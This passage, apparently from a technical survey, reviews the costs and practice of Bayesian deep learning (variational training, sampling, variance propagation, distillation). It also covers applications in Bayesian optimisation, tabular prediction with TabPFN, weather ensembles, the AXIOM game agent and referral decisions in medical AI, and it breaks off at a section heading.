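Kirchhof and colleagues accept that separate aleatoric and epistemic scores have been useful in structured tasks such as classification, but argue that they fail for language-model agents, which exchange several messages with a user and can act to change what they know. For example, a user might write "book a table for Friday" without naming a restaurant. Given only that message, more training data would not reveal which restaurant the user means, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric and irreducible, even though the agent can remove it by asking one question.

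An ensemble doesn't solve this. Ten models might all spread their probability over the same five restaurants. Entropy would then be high, but the models wouldn't disagree, so an agent that seeks information only when disagreement is high would never ask. The models might also all put nearly all their probability on the user's usual restaurant, in which case entropy and disagreement would both be low and the agent would book it without checking. The agent needs to estimate how much each possible question, search or test would improve its decision. Mutual information can measure part of this if it is computed with the user's reply instead of the choice of network, but the agent then needs a model of what the user might say.

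## Costs, storage and software

Training is no longer the main obstacle for the best methods that learn a distribution over a network's weights. Prediction with them can still take hundreds of times as much computation as with an ordinary network.

### Training

IVON, the variational method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight, comes closest to ordinary training in training time. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) timed it against AdamW in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. The last column is five times the AdamW time, which is what an ensemble of five would take on the same hardware.

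| Network | AdamW | IVON | Extra memory for IVON | Five AdamW networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, image classification | 0.38 hours | 0.38 hours | none | 1.9 hours |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 15.0 hours | 18.5 hours | 6% | 75 hours |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 hours | 44.7 hours | 17% | 188 hours |

Shen and colleagues say the two methods need nearly the same computing resources. This is true of the small image network, but the language models took 19% to 23% longer to train. The team suggests that the extra time comes from drawing random weights at every step and from code they had not fully optimised. For adapters, the overhead was under 1%. VOGN, an older variational method, took 0.68 hours on the image network because it squares the gradient of each training example separately.

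Sampling takes longer than ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it now takes about as long, down from 10 or 100 times as long, but their estimate leaves out the training that gives each chain its starting point. Including that training makes sampling comparable to a deep ensemble, not to a single network. Ten chains require training ten networks and then sampling for about as long again, or roughly the time of twenty ordinary training runs.

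Samplers that use the full dataset at every step also remain too slow for large datasets. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* describes a sampler up to ten times faster than its predecessor, which runs 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps per chain. Each step computes the gradient twice, so one chain passes through the training data 120,000 times. Shen and colleagues needed about 30 hours on eight A100 processors for 200 passes through ImageNet. At that speed, a single chain on ImageNet would take about two years on the same processors.

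### Step size, noise and batch size

Minibatch samplers avoid those full passes, but their results depend on settings that matter much less in ordinary training. In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, each update deliberately adds noise of variance 2ε/N, where ε is the step size and N the number of training examples. A minibatch of B examples adds noise of its own, with variance ε²s²/B, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient from one example to the next. The ratio of unplanned to planned noise is therefore

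εNs² / (2B)

The table shows its effect for 50,000 examples and s = 1. A variance of 1 in the last column would be correct.

| Step size | Batch size | Unplanned noise relative to planned | Resulting variance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.025 | 1.025 |

Reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 100 to fit a smaller processor nearly triples the variance of the weights, even though the data and the prior are unchanged. The small step size in the last row almost removes the error, but the sampler then needs about a hundred times as many steps to cover the same distance.

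Real minibatch noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. Sommer and colleagues measured the resulting error on ten-dimensional distributions for which they knew the exact answers. On a Gaussian with equal noise in every direction, their uncorrected sampler misjudged the variances by about 8% (converted from the published squared errors). When the noise was correlated between directions, the error was about 100%. Rescaling the gradients reduced it to about 33%. The rescaling treats each weight separately, because estimating the correlations between millions of weights would take too much computation.

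IVON also has a sensitive setting, the initial curvature estimate h₀. A small h₀ means a large initial variance and so a lot of noise. Shen and colleagues trained the image network with twelve values of h₀. Accuracy was between 92% and 93% for every value from 0.1 to 5, but fell to 87% at 0.01 and to chance level, 10%, at 0.001. The failed network had the lowest ECE of the twelve, 0.003, because it gave every class about a 10% chance and was right about 10% of the time. Yet they chose 0.001 for GPT-2, so a setting that works for one network can make another fail. They found the GPT-2 settings by a search on a smaller model, and their training times don't include that search.

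According to Sommer and Rügamer, methods that adapt these settings automatically help only partly. They want researchers to publish their settings and failed runs so that each team doesn't have to start from nothing.

### Checking that the sampler has settled

In classical statistics, the usual check runs several chains from different starting points and asks whether they agree. For each parameter it computes roughly

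R̂ = √((V_within + V_between) / V_within)

V_within is the average variance inside a chain, and V_between is the variance of the chains' averages. If all the chains have settled on the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. Statisticians often require it to be below 1.01.

Neural networks can fail this test when nothing is wrong. Suppose two chains reach the same function, but with two neurons in swapped positions. One weight might then vary around 2 in the first chain and around −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. V_within is 0.01 and V_between is 4.5, so R̂ is about 21, which indicates a serious failure even though the two chains make identical predictions.

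Comparing the chains' predictions instead of their weights avoids this problem, but the test can still give the wrong result. Chains that start from well-trained networks already agree on most familiar inputs, so they can pass the test before they have explored anything. Chains that find different solutions may fail it because they disagree on new inputs, although a good Bayesian average needs that disagreement. Sommer and Rügamer warn that such tests can encourage misleading uniformity, and they consider finding a suitable test an open problem.

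Another standard measure, the effective sample size, estimates how many independent samples would give as much information as the chain. Consecutive samples resemble each other, so *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* aims for an effective size of about 10% of the total. The calculation becomes slow for large networks, so the method checks only a subset of the weights when there are more than 2,000.

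Developers can still score the averaged predictions on held-out data with a proper scoring rule. This shows whether the predictions are good on that kind of data, but not whether they come from the posterior. With only this score, a sampled network has no stronger guarantee than an ensemble on inputs unlike the held-out data.

### Running many networks for one answer

Each posterior sample is a complete set of weights and needs its own forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. Sommer and Rügamer compared recent sampled networks by the number of passes they need. The most demanding needed up to 1,000 times as many as an ordinary network, even with the work divided among ten processor cores. If an ordinary network takes 5 milliseconds, a thousandfold increase makes that 5 seconds, too slow for a car's pedestrian detector.

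Few uses need that many samples. If the probabilities from single networks have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 10 independent samples has a standard error of 0.06, which falls to 0.02 with 100 samples and 0.006 with 1,000. Most decisions don't depend on the difference between 0.02 and 0.006. Sommer and Rügamer note that estimating rare outcomes takes more samples than estimating an average, so a safety team may still want 1,000.

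Variational methods also need several passes to give their best results. For their main IVON figures, Shen and colleagues averaged predictions over 64 draws of the weights, which takes 64 passes per prediction. Using only the mean weights takes one pass. This gave about two thirds of IVON's improvement in log loss over plain stochastic gradient descent on ImageNet, but only about an eighth on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version with 200 classes. A team that adopts IVON because it takes little compute to train therefore has to test how much of the improvement remains with a single pass.

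### Storing the samples

An 8-billion-weight language model takes 16 GB of storage at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. The table shows the storage needed for different ways of representing uncertainty about the model.

| What the team stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 16 GB |
| A mean and a variance for every weight | 32 GB |
| Ten full samples, or an ensemble of ten | 160 GB |
| One network and ten samples of 218 million of its weights | about 20 GB |
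| One network and 1,000 samples of a 200,000-weight adapter | 16.4 GB |

The fourth row corresponds to the Llama 3 experiment of Duffield and colleagues. This setup also saves computation, because the earlier layers give the same result for every sample and have to run only once. For ten samples, only the last of the model's 32 blocks and the output layer run ten times. By a rough count of weights, the total is about twice the computation of one ordinary pass.

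The drawback is that the ten versions share 97% of their weights. If an early layer treats two drugs with similar names as the same drug, all ten versions will have that error and may predict the same wrong dose. The adapter results in the previous section are consistent with this, since the predictions of adapters trained separately on one base model differed much less than those of full networks.

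For most networks, Sommer and Rügamer recommend saving nearly all samples to disk and selecting from them later. The common alternative, thinning, keeps only every tenth or hundredth sample and discards the rest without checking which were useful. Sommer and Rügamer argue that an organisation able to train a model like GPT-5 can also afford the disks to store many copies of it. Prediction is still a problem, because the weights must also be in the processors' memory when a user asks a question. Ten full copies of the 8-billion-weight model would fill the memory of two 80 GB processors, leaving no room for the computation.

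### Distillation and partly Bayesian networks

Distillation replaces many sampled networks with one or a few. In the simplest form, a developer runs all the sampled networks on a set of inputs, averages their predictions, and trains one new network, the student, to reproduce the averages. Prediction then takes the same amount of compute as with an ordinary network. But the student's output doesn't show whether the sampled networks disagreed or all gave uncertain predictions, since both can average to 50%. Keeping that distinction requires a second output for the disagreement, or several students.

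Sommer and Rügamer use "distillation" more broadly, for any method that compresses a large set of samples into a smaller, more informative one. A developer could choose a representative subset, weight the samples unequally, or run them one at a time and stop once the answer is clear. They call distillation a key strategy but report no measurements of how much accuracy or calibration it loses, so its main promise is untested in their argument. They do propose shared collections of posterior samples on which researchers could test it.

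Another remedy is to treat only part of the network as uncertain, as the last-layer Laplace approximation does with the final layer. Papamarkou and colleagues consider such hybrids promising because they model uncertainty where doing so takes the least computation and is most useful. The drawback of the last-layer method, as with the shared Llama layers, is that it doesn't capture uncertainty about the features that earlier layers extract.

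Bayesian adapters involve a further approximation. The correction BA is the product of two uncertain matrices, and Cong and colleagues point out that the product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. If an entry of each matrix has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their product is close to zero more often than a Gaussian variable with the same variance, and also far from zero more often. The method's assumptions are therefore simple to state for B and A, but harder to state for the model's actual weights.

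### Predicting without sampling

Variance propagation gets an uncertainty estimate from a single pass by carrying two numbers through the network for each unit, a mean and a variance. For one weight w and one input x that vary independently, the output wx has

mean = μ_w μ_x

variance = (σ_w² + μ_w²) σ_x² + σ_w² μ_x²

If w has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and x has mean 3 and variance 0.5, the output has mean 6 and variance 2.95.

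Non-linear layers are harder because applying the function to the mean input doesn't generally give the mean output. For example, one common unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, applying the function to the mean gives 0, but the mean output is 0.40. An earlier method, Streamlining, applied the function to the mean, so its means were the same as those of a network that ignores variances, and it ranked cases no better than that network.

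*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the true average instead. It also derives a better rule for normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values. The method leaves out correlations between units, because tracking them in a transformer would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much memory. To correct errors that build up from layer to layer, it fits a few scaling factors on held-out data, much as temperature scaling does.

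Tests of the method used networks trained with IVON and included a temperature-scaled baseline, which many Bayesian studies leave out. Coverage is the share of cases a model can answer with at most 1% of its answers wrong.

| Test | Method | Relative time | Accuracy | Coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 1.0 | 77.2% | 23.5% | 0.013 |
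| | Four samples | 4.0 | 76.9% | 23.0% | 0.016 |
| | Variance propagation | 2.9 | 77.5% | 23.8% | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 0.9 | 87.2% | 51.9% | 0.028 |
| | Four samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 56.0% | 0.020 |
| | Variance propagation | 2.6 | 88.1% | 56.9% | 0.019 |
| Questions about images (VQAv2) | Mean weights, temperature-scaled | 1.0 | 73.8% | 22.1% | 0.037 |
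| | Four samples | 4.0 | 73.5% | 22.7% | 0.022 |
| | Variance propagation | 2.3 | 73.8% | 24.6% | 0.032 |

On ImageNet, the method took nearly three times as long as temperature scaling for almost no gain. On the other two tests, it let the model answer more cases at the same error rate, though using four samples gave better calibration on VQAv2.

Four samples make a weak baseline, since Shen and colleagues used 64. But Wieczorek and colleagues tested the same ImageNet networks, so we can compare the published figures. Shen and colleagues report 77.5% accuracy and a log loss of 0.87 with 64 samples, while variance propagation gives 77.5% and 0.86. The two groups' results for the mean weights agree closely, so the comparison is probably fair. It suggests that one slower pass can replace 64 ordinary ones on this task.

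The method roughly doubles the memory needed for prediction. Because it follows a single Gaussian, it also cannot represent the separate solutions in an ensemble. Wieczorek and colleagues did not test it on text generation, where each uncertain word affects all later ones, or on posteriors other than IVON's.

### Software and shared benchmarks

Some of these methods are now easy to try. Duffield and colleagues wrote *posteriors*, a library for PyTorch, the most common deep learning framework. It lets developers switch between Laplace, variational and sampling methods without changing most of their program. They built it because older packages didn't suit large networks. Stan, which statisticians use widely, cannot use minibatches, and BlackJAX is mainly for full-data methods and doesn't work with PyTorch.

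The library, as described in 2024, lacked KFAC, which was the more accurate form of the Laplace approximation in the adapter tests above. It also did not cover methods designed for a particular kind of output, including some last-layer methods.

According to Sommer and Rügamer, the larger gap in 2026 comes after sampling, where developers have few tools for storing and compressing thousands of weight settings and running them for users. ArviZ, a standard package for checking samplers, covers only classical models and tests.

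Papamarkou and colleagues argue that the standard image benchmarks favour ordinary networks because they score only accuracy. They propose tasks in which a system chooses its next experiment or decides when to gather more data. A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference instead scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This measures how well a method approximates the posterior, but a high score does not guarantee useful uncertainty estimates, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself did badly on distorted photographs.

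### Probabilistic hardware

Ordinary processors compute random numbers by exact arithmetic. Some companies are designing chips that instead produce samples from random physical fluctuations in their circuits. Papamarkou and colleagues hope that dedicated hardware could change which Bayesian methods are practical, but they give no measurements.

Normal Computing, where Duffield and colleagues worked when they wrote their library, has built and tested a prototype with eight coupled electrical circuits. It samples from small Gaussian distributions and inverts small matrices. Extropic, another company, projected in 2025 from an analysis of a planned device that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor. Neither result involves a posterior over the weights of a modern network.

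Generating random numbers more efficiently would make little difference on its own. When Cong and colleagues trained an adapter with IVON, drawing the random weights took less than 1% of the time for each step. To help much, a chip would have to speed up the passes through the network, which ordinary processors already do well, or carry out the whole sampling process physically for millions of connected weights.

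### Do Bayesian versions arrive years late?

Critics complain that by the time someone has made a Bayesian version of a model, practitioners have moved on to a newer one. The studies covered so far allow a rough test of this claim.

| Model | Release | Bayesian version | Weights treated as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2024 | All, up to 773 million |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | July 2023 | June 2024 | About 200,000 |
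| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | April 2024 | June 2024 | 218 million |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | September 2024 | June 2025 | A low-rank adapter |

The complaint is fair for whole language models trained from scratch, where the delay was five years, but for partly Bayesian versions the delay was between two months and a year. Some of the five-year delay also reflects academic budgets. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on eight processors for up to three days, and could not have trained a leading 2024 model on that equipment by any method.

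The delay is longest for methods that need new mathematics for each kind of layer. KFAC covered simple networks in 2015, convolutional networks in 2016 and recurrent networks in 2018, but it did not cover transformers, which date from 2017, until around 2024. Wieczorek and colleagues published their rule for layer normalisation in 2026, ten years after the technique appeared. IVON, minibatch samplers and deep ensembles need only the gradients that ordinary training computes, so a team can apply them to a new design as soon as it can train that design.

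## Tasks on which probabilistic learning already matches or beats ordinary networks

Probabilistic methods match or beat ordinary networks at choosing experiments, predicting from small and medium-sized data tables, forecasting the weather, and learning simple games from little play. Neither Gaussian processes, the usual method for choosing experiments, nor the game-playing system AXIOM contains a neural network. The best systems for tables and weather are deep networks trained to output probabilities.

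### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting, such as the temperature of a chemical reaction, when each test is slow or expensive. After each test, a program fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. According to *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023), people almost always use a Gaussian process for this, often without checking whether another model would suit the problem better.

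A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two settings should agree. A common one is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

It equals 1 for identical settings and approaches 0 when they are much further apart than the distance ℓ. Given the n results so far, y, the prediction for an untested setting x is a Gaussian with

mean = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

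K contains the kernel value for every pair of tested settings, kₓ contains the values between x and each tested setting, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior variance is smallest near tested settings. Once the kernel and σ² are fixed, these formulas give the exact posterior, which is infeasible to compute for a neural network.

Suppose a chemist has tested 100°C and 120°C and measured yields of 0 and 1, on a scale where 0 is the yield expected beforehand. Take ℓ = 10 degrees and no measurement noise. For each candidate temperature, the program computes the expected improvement over the best result so far, b:

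EI = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (m − b) / s

Here m and s are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard Gaussian.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110°C | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 125°C | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 130°C | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 140°C | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

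Of these four, the program would test 130°C next. If it used only predicted yields, it would choose 125°C, close to a temperature the chemist has already tried. After the test, the program adds the result to y and repeats the calculation.

The main limit is the size of the matrix K. Solving the equations takes time proportional to n³, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. At eight bytes per entry, storing K takes 8 megabytes for 1,000 results and 80 gigabytes for 100,000. These limits hardly matter when each result takes a day in a laboratory, but they rule out the exact method for millions of photographs.

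*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates* compared Gaussian processes with several kinds of Bayesian neural network. For problems with many inputs, it found that similarity measures derived from neural networks were valuable, and that the most useful model was a Bayesian neural network with infinitely wide layers, ahead of networks that learned their own features from the data. That model is itself a Gaussian process with an unusual kernel, as the earlier result on wide networks shows.

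### Predicting from tables

Much of the data in business and medicine comes as tables, with a row for each customer or patient. For years the default method was gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Prior-fitted networks now do better on many tables. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced them as a way to approximate the posterior predictive for any prior from which a program can draw data. Training repeats four steps:

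1. Draw a random rule that relates inputs to outcomes from the prior.
2. Use the rule to generate a synthetic table.
3. Give a transformer most of the rows with their outcomes, and the remaining rows without them.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce the log loss of its predictions for the missing outcomes.

Because log loss is a proper score, the network minimizes its expected loss by outputting the posterior predictive, which here is an average over all the rules that could have produced the rows shown. Suppose each synthetic table records tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among tables with 7 heads in 10 tosses, the next toss lands heads two thirds of the time, so training pushes the network towards 0.667, the exact posterior mean given earlier.

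The trained network can then take a real table as input and make predictions in one pass, without changing its weights. Sampling and variational inference have to start again for each dataset, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains, while a prior-fitted network does most of its computation once, during training. Like an ordinary network, it has a single set of weights. The Bayesian average is over rules for generating tables, and the network never explicitly represents the posterior over those rules.

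The network may still miss the exact posterior predictive, according to *TabCUQ* (2026), because its architecture may be unable to represent it, the number of synthetic tables is finite, and training is imperfect. *Universal priors* (2026) tested a related transformer on problems simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian answer, and found that the transformer came very close to it. However, the paper measured the gap relative to the exact method's error and chose cases where that error was large, which makes the gap look smaller. Even a perfect match would be exact only under the synthetic prior, which may not resemble a particular hospital's patients.

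TabPFN is the best-known network of this type. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, compares the September 2026 version with other methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. The scores are Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten of every eleven comparisons. The other methods in this table are ensembles whose settings the benchmark's developers tuned for each dataset.

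| Method | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 seconds |
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1474 | 2,951 seconds |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1404 | 417 seconds |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1394 | 1,346 seconds |
| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1352 | 693 seconds |

The time for TabPFN-3.5 excludes its training on synthetic tables. The company also has an interest in the result, and several of its staff helped create TabArena. But a lead of nearly 400 points over the best tuned network is too large to be explained by small choices in the comparison. TabPFN-3.5 also ranked first on ScoringBench, which uses proper scoring rules to evaluate the whole predicted distribution on 101 tables of at most 3,000 rows.

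The advantage shrinks on large tables and on tables whose test rows differ systematically from the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026), whose authors include Prior Labs staff, tested three networks of this general kind, including the older TabPFN-2.6, on 142 datasets. They did best on small tables with randomly chosen test rows and were competitive on many others with up to 100,000 rows. Trees and ordinary networks won on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The large-table result exaggerates TabPFN-2.6's weakness, because the study did not run it above 100,000 rows and used the score of an untuned random forest instead.

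TabPFN-3.5 accepts up to a million rows, but tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still beat it on tables with more than 100,000. They also lead on grouped data and on data where a model has to predict later cases from earlier ones, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best methods on both kinds of data when tables have fewer than 100,000 rows.

TabPFN-3.5's result on grouped data depends on whether the data includes the column that identifies each group, which the benchmark normally removes. When Prior Labs put it back, TabPFN-3.5 rose from sixth to first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows, and from ninth to fourth when larger tables were included. Prior Labs argues that this is fair because tuned models already benefit from group information when their settings are chosen. But the company tried the column only with the default versions of rival models, and it concedes that the tuned versions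 might have gained from it too.

A model can be more accurate than its rivals and still give wrong probabilities. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and fixed the analysis in advance. The main comparison was between TabPFN-3.5 and a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps it stable when few patients have the outcome. TabPFN-3.5's calibration error was equivalent to the regression's in 44 of 48 scenarios and lower in the other four, all of which had only 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them.

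This result is modest for a network that beats most other methods on benchmarks, but the test could not detect small differences. In 12 scenarios, even predictions equal to the true risks counted as only equivalent to the regression's. One of the four ways of generating outcomes also matched the assumptions of logistic regression exactly.

Another network in the study, TabICLv2, did worse, partly because its developers had fixed its softmax temperature at 0.9. With 3,000 patients and an outcome affecting 10% of them, changing the temperature to 1 removed about half of its calibration error. A network trained to approximate a posterior predictive can therefore still need temperature scaling.

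It also did not protect against distribution shift. On real clinical data, no model stayed calibrated when the outcome was more common or less common in a new population. Recalibrating on 500 local patients largely restored calibration. In simulations with a development set of 500 patients, recalibrating on only 100 made calibration worse.

Researchers are also trying TabPFN in Bayesian optimisation. Rogers and Ponnada (2026), whom Prior Labs cites, describe it as competitive with the state of the art without training for each task. If other groups confirm this, a deep network trained to approximate Bayesian inference could replace the Gaussian process in some of its main uses.

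### Forecasting the weather

Small errors in a weather forecast grow over time, so forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points. The members of the resulting ensemble are forecasts, usually from the same model, rather than separately trained networks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 altered copies of its physics-based model in this way.

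The first neural weather models gave a single forecast, and Lang and Magnusson note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that these forecasts were typically too smooth. This is because the models were trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, and the temperature will be 10°C in one case and 20°C in the other. A forecast of 15°C has an expected squared error of 25, compared with 50 for a forecast of either 10°C or 20°C. Training therefore favours a forecast of 15°C, even though that temperature will not occur.

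Several newer models use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, as their loss. It is a proper score for forecasts of quantities:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the observation, and the second rewards spread. Lower scores are better. In the storm example, always forecasting 15°C scores 5, while an ensemble with half its members at 10°C and half at 20°C scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

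During training, a model can produce only a few members at a time, which biases the estimate of the spread term. A corrected version, the fair CRPS, removes the bias, but if all members but one match the observation exactly, the score is zero however far off the last one is. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a network on an "almost fair" version, which avoids this problem and removes nearly all the bias.

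ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes how such a network produces different forecasts. During training, developers add random noise to the network and run it in groups of four. The network learns to turn the noise into realistic differences between forecasts, so after training, new noise produces another plausible forecast.

GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, starts from a map of pure noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the recent weather. Repeating the process with different noise gives different forecasts.

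Sonny-ENS gets its variety from dropout and three separately trained networks. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reports the training compute in this table. The figures are for different kinds of processor, so they are only roughly comparable. A target is one weather variable at one lead time.

| Model | Method | Training | Compared with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS | Injected noise, CRPS loss | 896 H100-days | Better for most variables and times ahead |
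| GenCast | Diffusion | 160 TPUv5-days | Better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets |
| Sonny-ENS | Dropout, CRPS loss | 2.7 A40-days | Better on 96% of 570 targets |

Sonny-ENS's average CRPS was 8.3% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble over forecasts of one to ten days. Part of this lead arose because Cheon started Sonny-ENS from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that is unavailable in real time, while the physics-based ensemble started from operational estimates. Starting Sonny-ENS from an operational estimate raised its CRPS by 9–14% on the first day, but by less than 1.5% after day ten. FGN, a network trained with far more compute, still had a CRPS 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS.

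The spread of the Sonny-ENS forecasts matched their typical error almost exactly, with a ratio of 0.99 where 1 is ideal. Dropout created initial differences between the forecasts, mostly in the tropics, but over three days these differences grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50° north and only 1.5 at the equator. This growth pattern had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard physical measure of where the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances, although nothing in the training specified the pattern.

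Earlier weather ensembles made with dropout or separately trained networks had too little spread, so the CRPS loss probably matters more than the source of randomness. Using one network instead of three worsened Sonny-ENS's CRPS by only 0.8%. These systems therefore show the benefit of training on a proper score, but they provide little evidence about the value of a posterior over weights. Weather forecasting also suits this training unusually well, because decades of records exist and the outcome of every forecast is known within days.

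ECMWF (2025) put its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts at a time and runs alongside the physics-based system. For forecasts several days ahead, ECMWF reports that the errors of its neural systems are typically 5–15% lower, with rain forecasts about 10% better. The advantage is less clear several weeks ahead, where Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS beat the physics-based ensemble on raw forecasts but was merely competitive with it once they corrected for each model's systematic errors.

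AIFS ENS does not replace the physics-based system. At launch, ECMWF said AIFS ENS produced forecasts over ten times faster than that system, but on a 31-kilometre grid instead of a 9-kilometre one. It also needed physics-based software to turn observations into a starting state. ECMWF has since released a second version, which adds ocean waves and snow.

### Learning games with explicit models

A probabilistic program uses ordinary instructions and random choices to describe how data arise. Learning means finding the programs or choices that best explain the observations. In a well-known example from 2015, a system built by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum learned new handwritten characters by inferring programs that could draw them. AXIOM applies a related idea to video games, using a fixed kind of model that grows as new objects and events appear.

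*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from the company VERSES and several universities, describes four connected parts, each a mixture of simple distributions:

- one groups the pixels of each frame into objects;
- one sorts the objects into types by colour and shape;
- one describes motion as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing;
- one predicts which pattern comes next, and what reward, from the player's action and the nearest object.

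AXIOM updates the probabilities in all four after every frame, by variational inference and without gradients. If no component explains a new observation well enough, it adds one. Every 500 frames, it looks for components it can merge without losing predictive value. For example, it may have a separate component for each place where a ball hit the bottom of the screen and the player lost points. Merging them gives the general rule that the player loses points whenever a ball hits the bottom.

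AXIOM chooses actions by active inference, which favors plans expected to bring both reward and information. It simulates many sequences of actions and, for each one, adds the expected reward to the information gain, the amount by which the results should change the model.

Its developers compared it with two deep reinforcement-learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games they designed for the purpose. Each system played 10,000 steps. The table gives the average total reward on six of the games.

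| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |

According to the paper's own figures, AXIOM beat both networks in six of the ten games, tied the better one in two, and was behind in Cross and Drive, although the text claims it did at least as well in every game. But its lead in games such as Hunt and Gold is very large. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It takes 0.27 to 0.55 seconds per step, including planning, which is faster than DreamerV3 but slower than BBF's 0.14 seconds.

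AXIOM's advantage did not come from seeking information, since it scored higher on eight of the ten games without doing so, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Merging components mattered much more on some games. Without merging, the reward fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt.

AXIOM also assumes from the start that scenes consist of distinct objects that move in simple ways and interact when close. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn this from pixels, and their scores improve with more play. The experiment therefore tests the built-in assumptions together with the Bayesian updating. Giving the networks the objects' positions and types would help separate their effects.

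AXIOM replaces deep learning entirely, but only on games with plain shapes in single colours. Its developers wrote the assumptions about objects by hand, and they expect that more complex games such as Atari and Minecraft will require a method for learning such assumptions from data. The results support using explicit models when data are scarce and people can describe the structure of the problem in advance. They provide no evidence about photographs or text, for which nobody has a comparably simple description.

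## Medical devices, vehicles and aircraft

In products whose failures can injure people, an uncertainty estimate is useful if it leads to better decisions, such as passing a scan to a doctor or slowing a car down. Whether a decision is better depends on how bad the possible outcomes are as well as how likely they are.

### When to pass a case to a person

Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 50 units and referring the case to an expert carries a loss of 1. If the chance of error is p, the expected loss from answering is 50p, so the system should refer the case when p is above 2%.

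Now suppose the model estimates a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 5%. It answers because the expected loss appears to be 0.5, but the true expected loss is 2.5, and the loss from referral is only 1. Over 1,000 such cases, this adds 1,500 units of avoidable loss and produces about 50 wrong answers instead of the predicted 10. The reverse mistake, estimating 5% when the truth is 1%, adds only 0.5 per case. Estimating 10% when the truth is 30% adds nothing, because the model refers the case either way. So calibration matters most near the threshold, while ECE averages over every level of confidence.

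The rule assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert gets a share e of referred cases wrong, the threshold rises to 2% + e. Blurred or ambiguous images are often hard for people too, so e may be large for the cases a model refers. If e is 4%, the threshold is 6%, and the model should itself answer a case where its chance of error is 5%.

The type of error matters as well. Suppose a missed disease does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Calling a patient healthy when the probability of disease is 5% has an expected harm of 2.5, while calling a patient ill when it is 95% has an expected harm of 0.05. Entropy is the same in both cases, so a system that uses it to decide which patients to refer treats them alike. *Not Just How Much, But Where*, discussed below, tries to fix this by splitting epistemic uncertainty by class.

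### Retinal photographs

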